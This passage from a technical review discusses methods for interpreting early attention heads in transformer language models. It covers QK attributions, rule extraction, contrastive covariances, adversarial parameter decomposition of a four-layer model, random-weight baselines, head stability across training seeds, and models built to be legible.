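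Such clear examples don't show how well the method works on typical early heads. Kamath and colleagues mostly chose texts in which people can already name the relation, such as opposites or correct answers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses a similar expansion to explain attention in a retrained language model, but its examples include a head in layer 8 with query features for large quantities and comparisons. HeadVis, the tool with which Luger and colleagues studied the early head that handles years, also uses QK attributions.

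### Position and competing tokens

QK attributions leave out most of the effect of position. Instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream, many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, so that the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the tokens. The same two features can then match strongly at a distance of 2 and weakly at a distance of 50, and no feature in the residual stream records this. Kamath and colleagues think that one can extend the method to such models, but they did not study the effect of position on induction. If a text mentioned several aunts, for example, the model might need to attend to the most recent one.

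This limit is especially serious for early heads, because where many of them attend depends largely on distance. A list of matching features would miss the main reason a head joins neighbouring word pieces or averages over the last 50 tokens.

Competition between tokens is even harder to explain. Researchers can calculate QK attributions for every token in the text, but they still have to search through them for the scores that explain why the head did not attend elsewhere.

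Franco and colleagues measured a token's score minus the average score of the others, which can hide a close competitor. Suppose one token scores 6, another scores 5.9 and 98 others score 0. The first exceeds the average of the others by about 5.94, but explaining that difference reveals almost nothing about why the first scores slightly higher than the second, which receives 42% of the attention.

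Liu and Deng approximate competition from the weights alone. They treat every autoencoder feature as a separate token and apply softmax to its scores with all the others. At every depth in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, they found query features that, in at least one head, give more than 95% of this simulated attention to ten key features. Most features are this selective in only a few heads. Removing a selective query feature also changed attention on real text more than removing a comparable feature did, with median ratios of 43 to 2,161 across their tests.

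They also report that features interact most strongly with attention in the middle layers. This is weaker evidence that early attention is less selective, because their measure averages each query feature's scores over all key features. Adding the same amount to all those scores would change the average but leave the attention pattern unchanged.

### Rules and their exceptions

Competition matters even in the first layer. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to turn pairs of features into explicit rules for GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head, then looked for pairs of input features that activate each output feature. One feature in layer 0 activates at "then" if "If" came earlier. This rule is a skip-trigram that ends in a feature instead of a predicted word.

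For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues paired each of the 100 most promising key features with 100 query features, giving 10,000 pairs. They ranked the pairs either by their weights or by their estimated effect on a small sample of text. They then tested 100 features from every head to see whether the best rules could predict when each feature was active.

About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. The rules worked best in the early layers. Features in later layers generally needed more rules and were still harder to predict. This supports the explanation that common tools are better suited to late layers.

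The test was fairly easy, however, because the rules had to separate the strongest activations from cases where the feature was inactive. They might do worse on weak activations. The decline in later layers could also come from poor input features or from relations that involve three tokens, which these rules can't express.

Some rules have exceptions that depend on tokens competing for a head's attention. For example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" might make "English" more likely, but Montreal should not. A head can implement this exception by giving "Montreal" a higher attention score than other Canadian cities, while its OV circuit makes "English" less likely when the head attends to it. If the text mentions both Vancouver and Montreal, attention to Montreal also takes weight away from Vancouver.

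Friedman and colleagues use the term "absence rule" for cases where a competing token suppresses a feature. They report such rules for more than a quarter of first-layer features in their abstract, and for more than a third in their introduction. Features were also less active, on average, in texts that contained the competing token. Someone who studies only the passages that activate a feature most will therefore tend to miss these rules. They also found a few features that depend on whether one pattern occurs more often than another.

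An early head can follow readable rules and still be hard to describe completely. The "If … then" rule is easy to state, but predicting the head's behaviour on a new text may require knowing which other tokens compete with "If" for attention.

### Contrasts between matching and mismatching pairs

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find the part of a head's queries and keys that handles one chosen relation, without training a dictionary. They collect queries together with keys that match them in some respect, and then with keys that don't match but are otherwise comparable. For each group they average the table of products between query and key dimensions, and subtract:

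$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{mismatch}]$$

Take a head with two dimensions, where the first records whether a word is singular (+1) or plural (−1) and the second records something unrelated. When query and key agree in number, the product of their first dimensions is always 1, and when they disagree it is always −1. The products that involve the second dimension have the same average in both groups. The difference is therefore

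$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which correctly identifies the first dimension. With real vectors, singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the relevant directions and an estimate of how many there are.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a toy model with known answers. A single head receives 16 items, each with a label and two hidden variables, and must find the item whose variables match those of a query. The head had 8 or 16 dimensions, and each variable needed between 2 and 12. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered the right number for each. In those cases, swapping the relevant parts of two keys moved all the attention from one item to the other.

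When the two variables together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head mixed them. Parts of one variable in the query interacted with parts of the other in the key, and the method no longer recovered the right dimensions. The heads still reached 99% accuracy with two-valued variables, so a head can perform well without keeping its relations separate. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax makes this possible, because the correct item only needs to score clearly higher than the rest. Accuracy was lower, about 85%, when the variables were continuous and the head had only 8 dimensions.

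The method also worked on some heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. One group of heads attends to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. In Llama, each of five categories needed only one dimension. Swapping the category parts of two keys moved much of the attention to an item from the wrong category, far more than swapping five random dimensions did. It didn't move all of the attention, so the heads must also use something else.

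Other heads find which box an object is in after reading a list such as "the jam is in box Z". They use both the object's place in the list, which took up two or three dimensions in Llama, and the object's identity, which took up nine or ten. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention to another box. Lee and colleagues divided the attention scores between these two causes, but part of each score remained unexplained. The division also depends on which cause one removes first, because the two sets of directions can overlap.

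In both experiments, Lee and colleagues knew which relation to look for and selected heads that performed it well. This is a serious limit for early heads whose relations have no name, because someone has to define a match before collecting examples. A researcher could easily build a contrast for "sap" and "iens", which together form a word. But few would have thought to compare "is" after "there" or "it" with other uses of "is" before Bushnaq and colleagues found a unit in layer 1 that seems to make this distinction.

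Contrasts can still test a description found in another way. If exchanging the directions for a proposed relation moves a head's attention as predicted on new text, the relation is probably real, even if it has no everyday name. But the toy model suggests that if an early head handles more relations than it has dimensions for, the directions found for one relation may also carry others, so exchanging them would change several relations at once.

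## Splitting the weights of an early attention layer into parts

Contrasting matching pairs with mismatching ones works only for relations someone has already thought of. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, doesn't need a list of relations. It splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts, trained so that the model needs only a few of them at each token. Researchers then work out what each part does. These parts come from the original weights, whereas the sparse replacements for attention layers imitate a layer's output and may compute it differently. Goodfire, the company behind the method, objects that dictionary methods treat a layer's weights as a black box.

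### Rank-one subcomponents

The method writes each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent $u_c v_c^{\top}$ measures the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. Unlike singular value decomposition, this method can use more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions, and their directions need not be perpendicular, so it could in principle separate relations that a head stores in superposition.

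A subcomponent can also span several heads. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has six heads per layer, and a single matrix computes the queries of all six as one vector, with 128 numbers for each head. The vector $u_c$ of a query subcomponent therefore has one segment per head. If several segments are large, the same property of a token changes the queries of several heads.

### Removing parts in the worst combination

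There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so training has to favour the useful ones. For every subcomponent at every token, a second network estimates a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the model's predictions, and 0 means that the model can do without it. During training the model runs with altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

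Here $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is always fully present, because $m_c$ is then 1 whatever $r_c$ is. One with an importance of 0 can be fully present, partly present or absent. Ideally, the predictions stay the same for every choice of the $r_c$.

Requiring only that the model still works when all the unimportant subcomponents are absent would be much easier, but a lookup table could meet that requirement. For every training text, one could invent a subcomponent that gives the right predictions for that text alone, then add one more so that they all sum to the original weights. These subcomponents would reveal nothing about how the model works. The stricter requirement rules them out because leaving a random half of them in place would ruin the predictions.

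Cancellation is another reason for the stricter requirement. If one subcomponent raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it. Both therefore count as important under the stricter requirement. Position signals cancelled like this in the one-layer model with interference weights.

There are too many combinations of removals to test them all, so training uses two kinds of sample. In one, the $r_c$ are random. In the other, a search adjusts them step by step to change the predictions as much as possible, which makes the method adversarial. Two penalties keep the description short. The first is on total importance. The second grows slightly faster than the share of tokens at which a subcomponent matters, so two subcomponents that each matter at 10% of tokens receive a smaller total penalty than one that matters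 at 20%. This discourages a subcomponent from combining two unrelated functions.

Judging by its dimensions, the network that estimates importance has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model itself. The decomposition therefore simplifies the weights, but the estimates of when each part matters come from a network that is itself hard to interpret. Researchers have to look at examples to learn when a part matters.

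### How query and key subcomponents pair up

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the attention score. Let $u_a$ and $v_a$ belong to query subcomponent $a$, and $\tilde u_b$ and $\tilde v_b$ to key subcomponent $b$. Leaving out the small remainders, the score in head $h$ is

$$s^{(h)}_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \sum_{a,b} (v_a \cdot x_i)\,\Big(u_a^{(h)\top} R_{j-i}\, \tilde u_b^{(h)}\Big)\,(\tilde v_b \cdot x_j)$$

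where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream at the two tokens after layer normalisation. The first factor measures how strongly the query token has the property that subcomponent $a$ looks for, and the last does the same for the key token. Both are the same in every head. Only the middle factor depends on the head and, through the rotation $R_{j-i}$, on the distance between the tokens. Two heads that use the same pair therefore look for the same kinds of token but may prefer different distances.

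Suppose both segments are the vector (1, 0) and the rotation turns by 30 degrees per token of distance. The middle factor is the cosine of the angle, so it is 0.87 for the previous token, 0 three tokens back and −1 six tokens back. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 such planes, which turn at different speeds. By combining them, a pair can favour nearby tokens or distant ones, or have a similar effect at many distances.

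Bushnaq and colleagues use the formula to calculate, from the weights alone, how strongly each pair interacts at each distance, after adjusting for the lengths of the vectors and the usual signs of the first and last factors. They also use it to calculate how much each pair adds to each score on a particular text. They can then subtract one pair's contribution and see what attention pattern remains.

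### What layer 1 contains

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues studied its attention mainly in layer 1, where 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents remained in use after training. These form 720 possible query–key pairs per head, compared with about 75,000 for the dictionaries that Wynroe and Sharkey trained on layer 2 of GPT-2 small. The layer seems to have few ways of choosing where to attend, but it can copy many different things from there.

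Several subcomponents have roles that are easy to describe. One subcomponent of the key weights matters only at line breaks and markers for the end of a text. One subcomponent of the value weights responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another responds to words for times and places, such as "December" and "South". Two subcomponents of the query weights matter mostly right after the first token of a text. The language model that labelled the subcomponents seems to have missed this role, which depends on position rather than on particular words.

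Other subcomponents are less clear. Of the five output subcomponents most closely aligned with what head 2 writes at syntax boundaries, the automatic labels describe one as lacking a clear pattern and another as active diffusely within words and phrases. So even when the parts of a decomposition are simple, some can be hard to understand.

No query or key subcomponent lies entirely within one head. This is only weak evidence that heads work together, since the training does not encourage a subcomponent to stay within one head, and small weights in the other heads may have no effect. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* nevertheless presents the method as addressing a persistent bottleneck, because no earlier method could automatically identify attention computations that span heads. The method also splits the scores that determine the attention patterns, while the transcoders of Jermyn and colleagues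 take those patterns as given.

### Attention to the previous token

Head 1 in layer 1 is a previous-token head. On average it gives about 60% of its attention to the token just before the current one, and several other heads in the layer also attend there. To find the weights responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues began with the largest query subcomponent, number 316, and the largest key subcomponent, number 329. The query subcomponent matters at 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. In the weights, their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, both in head 1 and in most other heads. Head 4 is the main exception.

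Bushnaq and colleagues then removed query subcomponents one at a time and measured the average attention to tokens at each distance. Removing subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any of the others made no visible difference, although removing a subcomponent that matters only occasionally would hardly change an average over many tokens.

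This experiment doesn't isolate the pair, because removing a query subcomponent also removes its interactions with every other key subcomponent. The formula for the score makes it possible to subtract only the pair's contribution. When Bushnaq and colleagues did this on sample texts, attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads where it had been at least moderately strong. Together, the results are good evidence that one rule directs several heads, but they don't show how much the model's predictions depend on that rule.

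Spreading the rule over several heads would be redundant if they all copied the same information. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read and write, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary more. Compared with random matrices, the heads overlapped about as much or slightly less in what they read, and about as much or slightly more in what they write. Bushnaq and colleagues call these differences from chance weak. Several heads thus seem to attend to the same recent tokens but copy different information from them. One possible reason is that a single head can read only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

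### Attention to syntax boundaries

Query subcomponent 316 also takes part in a second behaviour, with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "and". This key subcomponent matters at 16% of tokens. The query subcomponent is nearly always active, but the pair affects attention only when one of these tokens is present.

The heads use this pair at different distances. Head 4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 attend to those a few tokens back, and head 2 attends only mildly to very recent ones. Head 1 seems to attend more to the current token when that token is a boundary. The pattern in head 3 is less clear. Someone who studied the heads one by one might describe five or six behaviours, although one pair of subcomponents accounts for all of them.

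The model uses this information to close brackets, for example. Given the text `< u , v`, it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. At "v", the only important query subcomponent in layer 1 is the one that is nearly always active. At the opening "<", the key subcomponents for recent tokens and for boundaries both matter. So the layer attends to "<" because it is a recent token and a boundary, but some of the eight value subcomponents that matter there respond specifically to angle brackets. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the output subcomponents that layer 1 uses at "v", the probability of ">" fell to 0.015.

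### How always-active parts make heads look diffuse

The contributions of different pairs add up before softmax, so a pair that is always active affects the pattern of every other behaviour in the same head. Suppose a head favours recent tokens by adding 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the scores of the tokens one to four steps back. If the token four steps back is a comma and a boundary rule adds 3 to its score, the comma only ties with the token one step back.

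| Rule | 1 back | 2 back | 3 back | 4 back (comma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens only | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Boundaries only | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Each rule produces a recognisable pattern by itself, but together they produce one that looks spread out and changes whenever the comma moves. The preference for recent tokens acts much like the positional kernels that Gibson found in GPT-2 small.

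Nearly all the attention scores in layer 1 involve at least one subcomponent that is almost always active. A rarer relation between tokens therefore usually appears on top of a constant preference for recent tokens or boundaries. Looking at the texts on which such a subcomponent is strongest doesn't help much in interpreting it, because it matters for almost any text and the tokens may have nothing in common.

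This supports the explanation that early layers spread one relation over many heads, but some heads also mix several rules. The part of the previous-token rule in head 1 is easy to recognise, and researchers have long had a name for such heads. The rule is harder to see in heads where it is weaker and mixed with others. Analysing the heads together helps partly because it separates the rules within each head.

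Always-active parts are also difficult for the method itself. It separates two behaviours by finding tokens where only one of them matters. If the model uses both at every token, the penalties don't favour splitting them, so a subcomponent like number 316 could contain several rules.

### Attention from "is" to "it" and "there"

The third behaviour is much rarer. Query subcomponent 308 responds to linking verbs, such as forms of "to be", "seem", "appear" and "remain", but it usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. For example, it responds to "is" in "the challenge is enormous", but the model doesn't need it there. The model usually doesn't need it after "she", "he" or "they" either.

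The key subcomponents explain the difference. A query subcomponent can affect attention only if an earlier token activates a key subcomponent that matches it. Query subcomponent 308 has two strong matches, one that responds to "it" and another that responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both pairs are strongest in head 3 and weaker in head 5, and the first pair has essentially no effect in the other heads. This behaviour is therefore much less spread out across heads than the other two.

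The two pairs partly overlap. In one text containing "make it probable", the pair for "it" directed attention to the word "it", but the pair for "there" did not. The same four value subcomponents are the most likely to matter alongside either key subcomponent, and a fifth matters only alongside the one for "there". The layer seems to copy both grammar and content. Knowing which construction a verb belongs to should help with prediction, because "there is" and "she is" tend to continue differently.

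The detector is crude. A verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better model could have learned a cleaner version, but don't know whether this model is too small or layer 1 comes too early.

### Do low-level relations lack names?

Linguists call "is" a copula and have terms for both constructions that Bushnaq and colleagues noticed. In "there is a problem", "there" is existential because it introduces something that exists. In "it is unusual to see snow", "it" is expletive because it refers to nothing. This seems to fit the fifth candidate explanation, which predicts an early unit whose rule has no everyday name but makes sense to someone with the right vocabulary.

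However, the technical terms fit only loosely. The key subcomponent for "it" also matters in "it is mine", where "it" does refer to something, and the links to an unrelated "it" are not a grammatical construction. It is more accurate to say that linking verbs attend to an earlier "it", "there" or "here". This rule matches no standard category but can be stated in one sentence of ordinary English, although knowing the grammar probably helped Bushnaq and colleagues to recognise the pattern.

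The other two behaviours don't depend on special vocabulary either. One, attention to the previous token, has an obvious name. Bushnaq and colleagues coined the term "previous syntax boundary" movement for the other, but a list of punctuation marks explains most of it. In all three cases, the mixture of rules within heads seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the lack of a name.

These cases are biased towards that conclusion, because researchers can only write up the behaviours they recognise. Output subcomponent 362 in the same layer is a better candidate for a relation without a name. It is active on short stretches of text that seem to lie between an opening and a closing mark, but Bushnaq and colleagues could not work out which marks. Its automatic label instead mentions names, citations and formatting. The fifth explanation also requires a stated rule to predict behaviour on new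 text. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate their descriptions with many examples but do not score them on such predictions.

### Layer 0 and the later layers

For a comparison across depth, Bushnaq and colleagues provide counts for all four layers. They combine the attention and MLP subcomponents.

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Average number important at a token | Share of those in use |
|---|---|---|---|
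| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |

The last layer needs the most parts at once and layer 1 the fewest, which is not what one might expect if early layers were inherently messier. But these totals could hide a different trend in attention alone, and a part in one layer may be harder to understand than a part in another. Bushnaq and colleagues do not analyse any attention behaviour in layer 0, where the contrast with late layers should be greatest.

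The bracket example gives some idea of what the later layers do. In layer 2, two query subcomponents at "v" use information that layer 1 has already copied there. They match key subcomponents for opening brackets and similar marks, so this layer chooses where to attend more by content. Removing its attention output at "v" reduced the probability of ">" to 0.02 and made other closing brackets more likely. The model still expected a bracket but had largely lost track of which kind. Layer 3 returned to general attention to recent tokens and mattered much less. Removing all but one of its important output subcomponents lowered the probability only to 0.498. (The exception seems to set the overall size of the activations, and removing it as well ruined the prediction.)

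Layer 3 also uses a general rule for attention in "The princess lost her crown". At "lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The largest contribution comes from attention in layer 3, which carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost". The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, but the value subcomponent is more specific. Removing the output subcomponent that receives this information changes the model's top prediction to "his".

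Always-active parts therefore occur in both layer 1 and the last layer, so they can't by themselves explain why early attention is harder to interpret. The tools used to study attention may explain more of the difficulty. In the princess example, the result of a general attention rule appears almost directly in the choice between "her" and "his", whereas the results of the same kind of rule in layer 1 go through two more layers before the model makes a prediction.

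### How far to trust the decomposition

The search for the worst combination greatly changes which subcomponents count as important. In the princess example, Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of six that sufficed to predict "her". With only these six, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model's 0.586. But when the search chose which other subcomponents to leave in and which to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005. When they included the search in the selection process, they got a set of 150, and even then the worst combination lowered the probability to 0.443. They suspect that the same problem affects many published circuits that were found without such a search.

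The full decomposition doesn't withstand a long search either. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps, removing supposedly unimportant parts is much worse than random guessing.

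Some failure under a long search is unavoidable when a model uses superposition. Suppose 1,000 unused parts each change a score by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Their effects cancel, but removing only the parts that lower the score raises it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues made such failures harder to find by requiring the search to use the same removals for all 128 passages in a test, so it could not tailor them to the accidental noise in each passage. The failure at 160 steps may therefore reflect real flaws in the decomposition. Nobody knows how much robustness is enough. The figures also cover the whole model, so they don't show whether the attention weights in layer 1 are better or worse than the rest.

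The important subcomponents also don't capture everything the model does. With every subcomponent present, the loss is 2.72, almost the same as the original model's 2.71. With only the important ones at each token, it rises to 2.94, a loss the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

Another run would find somewhat different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from five random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the reading and writing directions separately, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. That is far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents, but transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 on a comparable measure. The number of parts in use was much more stable, staying between 6,500 and 7,000 when the available number varied eightfold. Bushnaq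 and colleagues think a model may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, the 15 query subcomponents in layer 1 are one useful description of the layer, and another decomposition could divide the same behaviours differently.

Layer 1 may be a particularly poor layer to generalise from. Subcomponents in its MLP interact unusually often, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the decomposition of this layer is "somewhat pathological". It is also the second of only four layers, so it may have to do work that a deeper model would do in later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues also chose the three attention behaviours by hand. Decomposing layer 0 of GPT-2 small would be a stronger test, because one could compare the parts with the averaging heads that Gibson described and the word pieces that Kamoda and colleagues recovered from the weights.

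## Comparisons with random, retrained and purpose-built models

In GPT-2 small, 97% of a sample of attention features from layer 0 were easy to interpret. The layer may have learned something interpretable, or its features may only look interpretable because its input comes directly from the words. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by applying the same tools to models with random weights, training the same architecture many times, and building models designed to be interpretable.

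### Models with random weights

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same average and spread. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomized only the other weights. In a third, they used the model as it was before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so two occurrences of "dog" had unrelated vectors.

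A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each description, the model judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the feature was active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores can distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

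A random model can produce readable features because its input is already readable. If a vector is a sum of feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W x = f_1 (W w_1) + f_2 (W w_2) + \dots + f_n (W w_n)$$

A random layer changes the features' directions but keeps their strengths $f_k$, so a feature for "dog" remains a feature for "dog" and is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they don't know which effect matters more in transformers.

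The trained and random models did have different kinds of features. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

Features for single tokens come almost directly from the input, so high scores in early layers are weak evidence that anyone has understood what those layers compute. This may also help explain why He and colleagues' scores for attention units in Pythia-160M fell with depth, since later units may be further from single tokens. However, Heap and colleagues studied the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector up through the layers. A random attention head blends the vectors of many tokens, so features from its output could be harder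 to interpret.

*SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with a wider set of tests. A simple classifier detected labelled concepts in the residual stream with 94% accuracy for the trained model and 84% for the random one. Autoencoders for the trained model also did significantly better on most tests that use labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The two studies are compatible, because Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can't show whether autoencoders learn anything from training.

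In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they kept the model's real activations and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores were also close for finding labelled concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

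If a head in layer 0 had random weights, it would rank partners for the word piece "iens" at random, and on average it would recover adjacent word pieces at about chance level, 0.5. Head 7 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small scored 0.88 in the analysis by Kamoda and colleagues, so it must have learned this relation during training.

### The same model trained again

If early heads were arbitrary mixtures of jobs, a model trained from a different random starting point, or seed, should mix them differently. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested how often heads recur across seeds. They trained 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers, using 50 seeds for each of the smaller designs and 5 for each of the two versions of GPT-2 small.

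Their measure compares attention patterns directly. It runs two models on the same text, treats each head's whole table of attention weights as one long vector, and takes the cosine similarity. For head $i$ in model $m$, stability is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_j\; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\!\left(A_i^{(m)}(p),\, A_j^{(n)}(p)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of trained models, $P$ is a set of 100 short texts, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$. A head gets a high score if every other model has a head with a similar pattern in that layer, regardless of the heads' indices.

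In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the last. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was always between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer of the other model, it usually still matched one at about the same depth, but matches for middle-layer heads were more scattered.

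This counts against the idea that early heads are arbitrary. If training divided a fixed set of early relations among the heads differently each time, most heads would have no close match. The solution did vary between training runs in the three-head toy model of linear regression, where one head served two problems. In language models, this kind of variation was greatest in the middle layers.

But a head that mixes several behaviors isn't necessarily arbitrary. For example, a head that combines a preference for recent tokens with attention to punctuation could appear in every training run and still be hard to interpret. Bali and colleagues also compared only where heads attend, so two heads that matched perfectly could still copy different information.

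Broad attention patterns also tend to score higher on this measure. If one head gives three tokens weights of (0.43, 0.32, 0.26) and another gives them the same weights in reverse order, their cosine similarity is 0.92. For the sharp patterns (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.02, 0.96), it is only 0.04. Two heads with broad attention can therefore score as similar even when they give the most weight to different tokens. This can't fully explain an average of 1.0 unless nearly all the first-layer heads spread their attention almost evenly. But Bali and colleagues also found that heads within an early layer resemble one another more than heads within a middle layer do, which makes a good match easier to find.

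Short texts raise the scores further. A head that averages over all the tokens so far and a head that attends only to the current token have a similarity of 0.68 on a text of 5 tokens, but 0.30 on a text of 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as texts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, especially in the middle layers. It is still unknown how stable early heads are on passages of a thousand tokens.

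Part of the instability comes from how the models are trained. AdamW, a common training method that keeps weights from growing large, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper designs and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable, though in the deeper designs the correlation ranged from −0.84 to −0.03. Larger query weights tend to produce sharper patterns, and differences between sharp patterns lower the stability measure most, so both findings may partly reflect how sharp the patterns are.

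The residual stream was more stable across training runs than the heads that write to it. This could mean that the heads in a layer write much the same information in every run, but with a different split between heads. If so, relations are most likely to be distributed across heads in the middle layers. The deeper the layer, the more its unstable heads also seemed to matter for predictions relative to its other heads, but these correlations were small and noisy.

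Early heads may recur across seeds because the statistics of the text largely determine what they learn. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives approximate formulas for the weights of a transformer without MLPs early in training. The formulas are built from three tables: how often one token directly follows another, how similar two tokens are in what comes before them, and which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text. None of the tables depends on the seed, though the paper did not compare seeds. The query and key weights grow more slowly than the others at first, so attention starts out nearly uniform. But the formulas are the same for every layer, so they would explain the depth pattern only if early layers later moved away from this common start less than middle layers do.

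### Attention whose values are readable by design

Another approach is to build a model whose parts have a fixed meaning and see where its attention is readable. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, did this with 12-layer models of 125 million parameters. In an ordinary head, a single number in the value vector means nothing in isolation. Oskin squeezed each of these numbers, called channels, into the range from 0 to 1:

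$$v = \sigma(W_v x)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps large negative inputs to numbers near 0 and large positive ones to numbers near 1, so one can read a channel as the degree to which some property is present at a token. A second version computes two such numbers, $a$ and $b$, and combines them into $ab$ ("both") or $a(1-b)$ ("the first but not the second"). Small penalties during training push the numbers towards 0 or 1.

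The heads' output remains unconstrained. When Oskin instead forced it to translate directly into words, the heads stopped responding to the text and just reproduced word frequencies. This gives some support to the view that a head's output vocabulary is a poor guide to its function.

Oskin sorted the channels into three classes. A channel is constant if its variance across tokens is below 0.003. Any other channel is selective if more than half of its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and fuzzy if not. With an ordinary MLP, about 60% of the channels in the second version were selective. The share was 70–95% in the deep half of the network, while shallow layers were noisy or nearly constant.

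Oskin then replaced the MLPs with readable ones, in which a quarter or half of the units perform logical operations on properties of the text. Only 30–35% of attention channels were now selective, and 64–69% were constant. In one such model, almost no channels in the shallow layers were selective, but 87–88% of those in layers 8 and 9 were.

A constant channel carries nothing from one token to another. If its value is $c$ at every token, the head's weighted average is

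$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, c = c$$

because the attention weights sum to one. The head could attend anywhere and the channel would give the same result. Oskin suggests a division of labour in which the readable MLPs take over the shallow, local work and leave attention to specialise in deeper layers.

This interpretation is plausible but goes beyond the experiment. An MLP processes only one position at a time, so it can't by itself join "sap" to "iens" or collect recent words. Oskin's readable MLPs can do some of this because they include units that scan the preceding text with a fading memory. One could test whether these units replaced early attention by removing them, retraining the model, and checking whether shallow channels became selective again.

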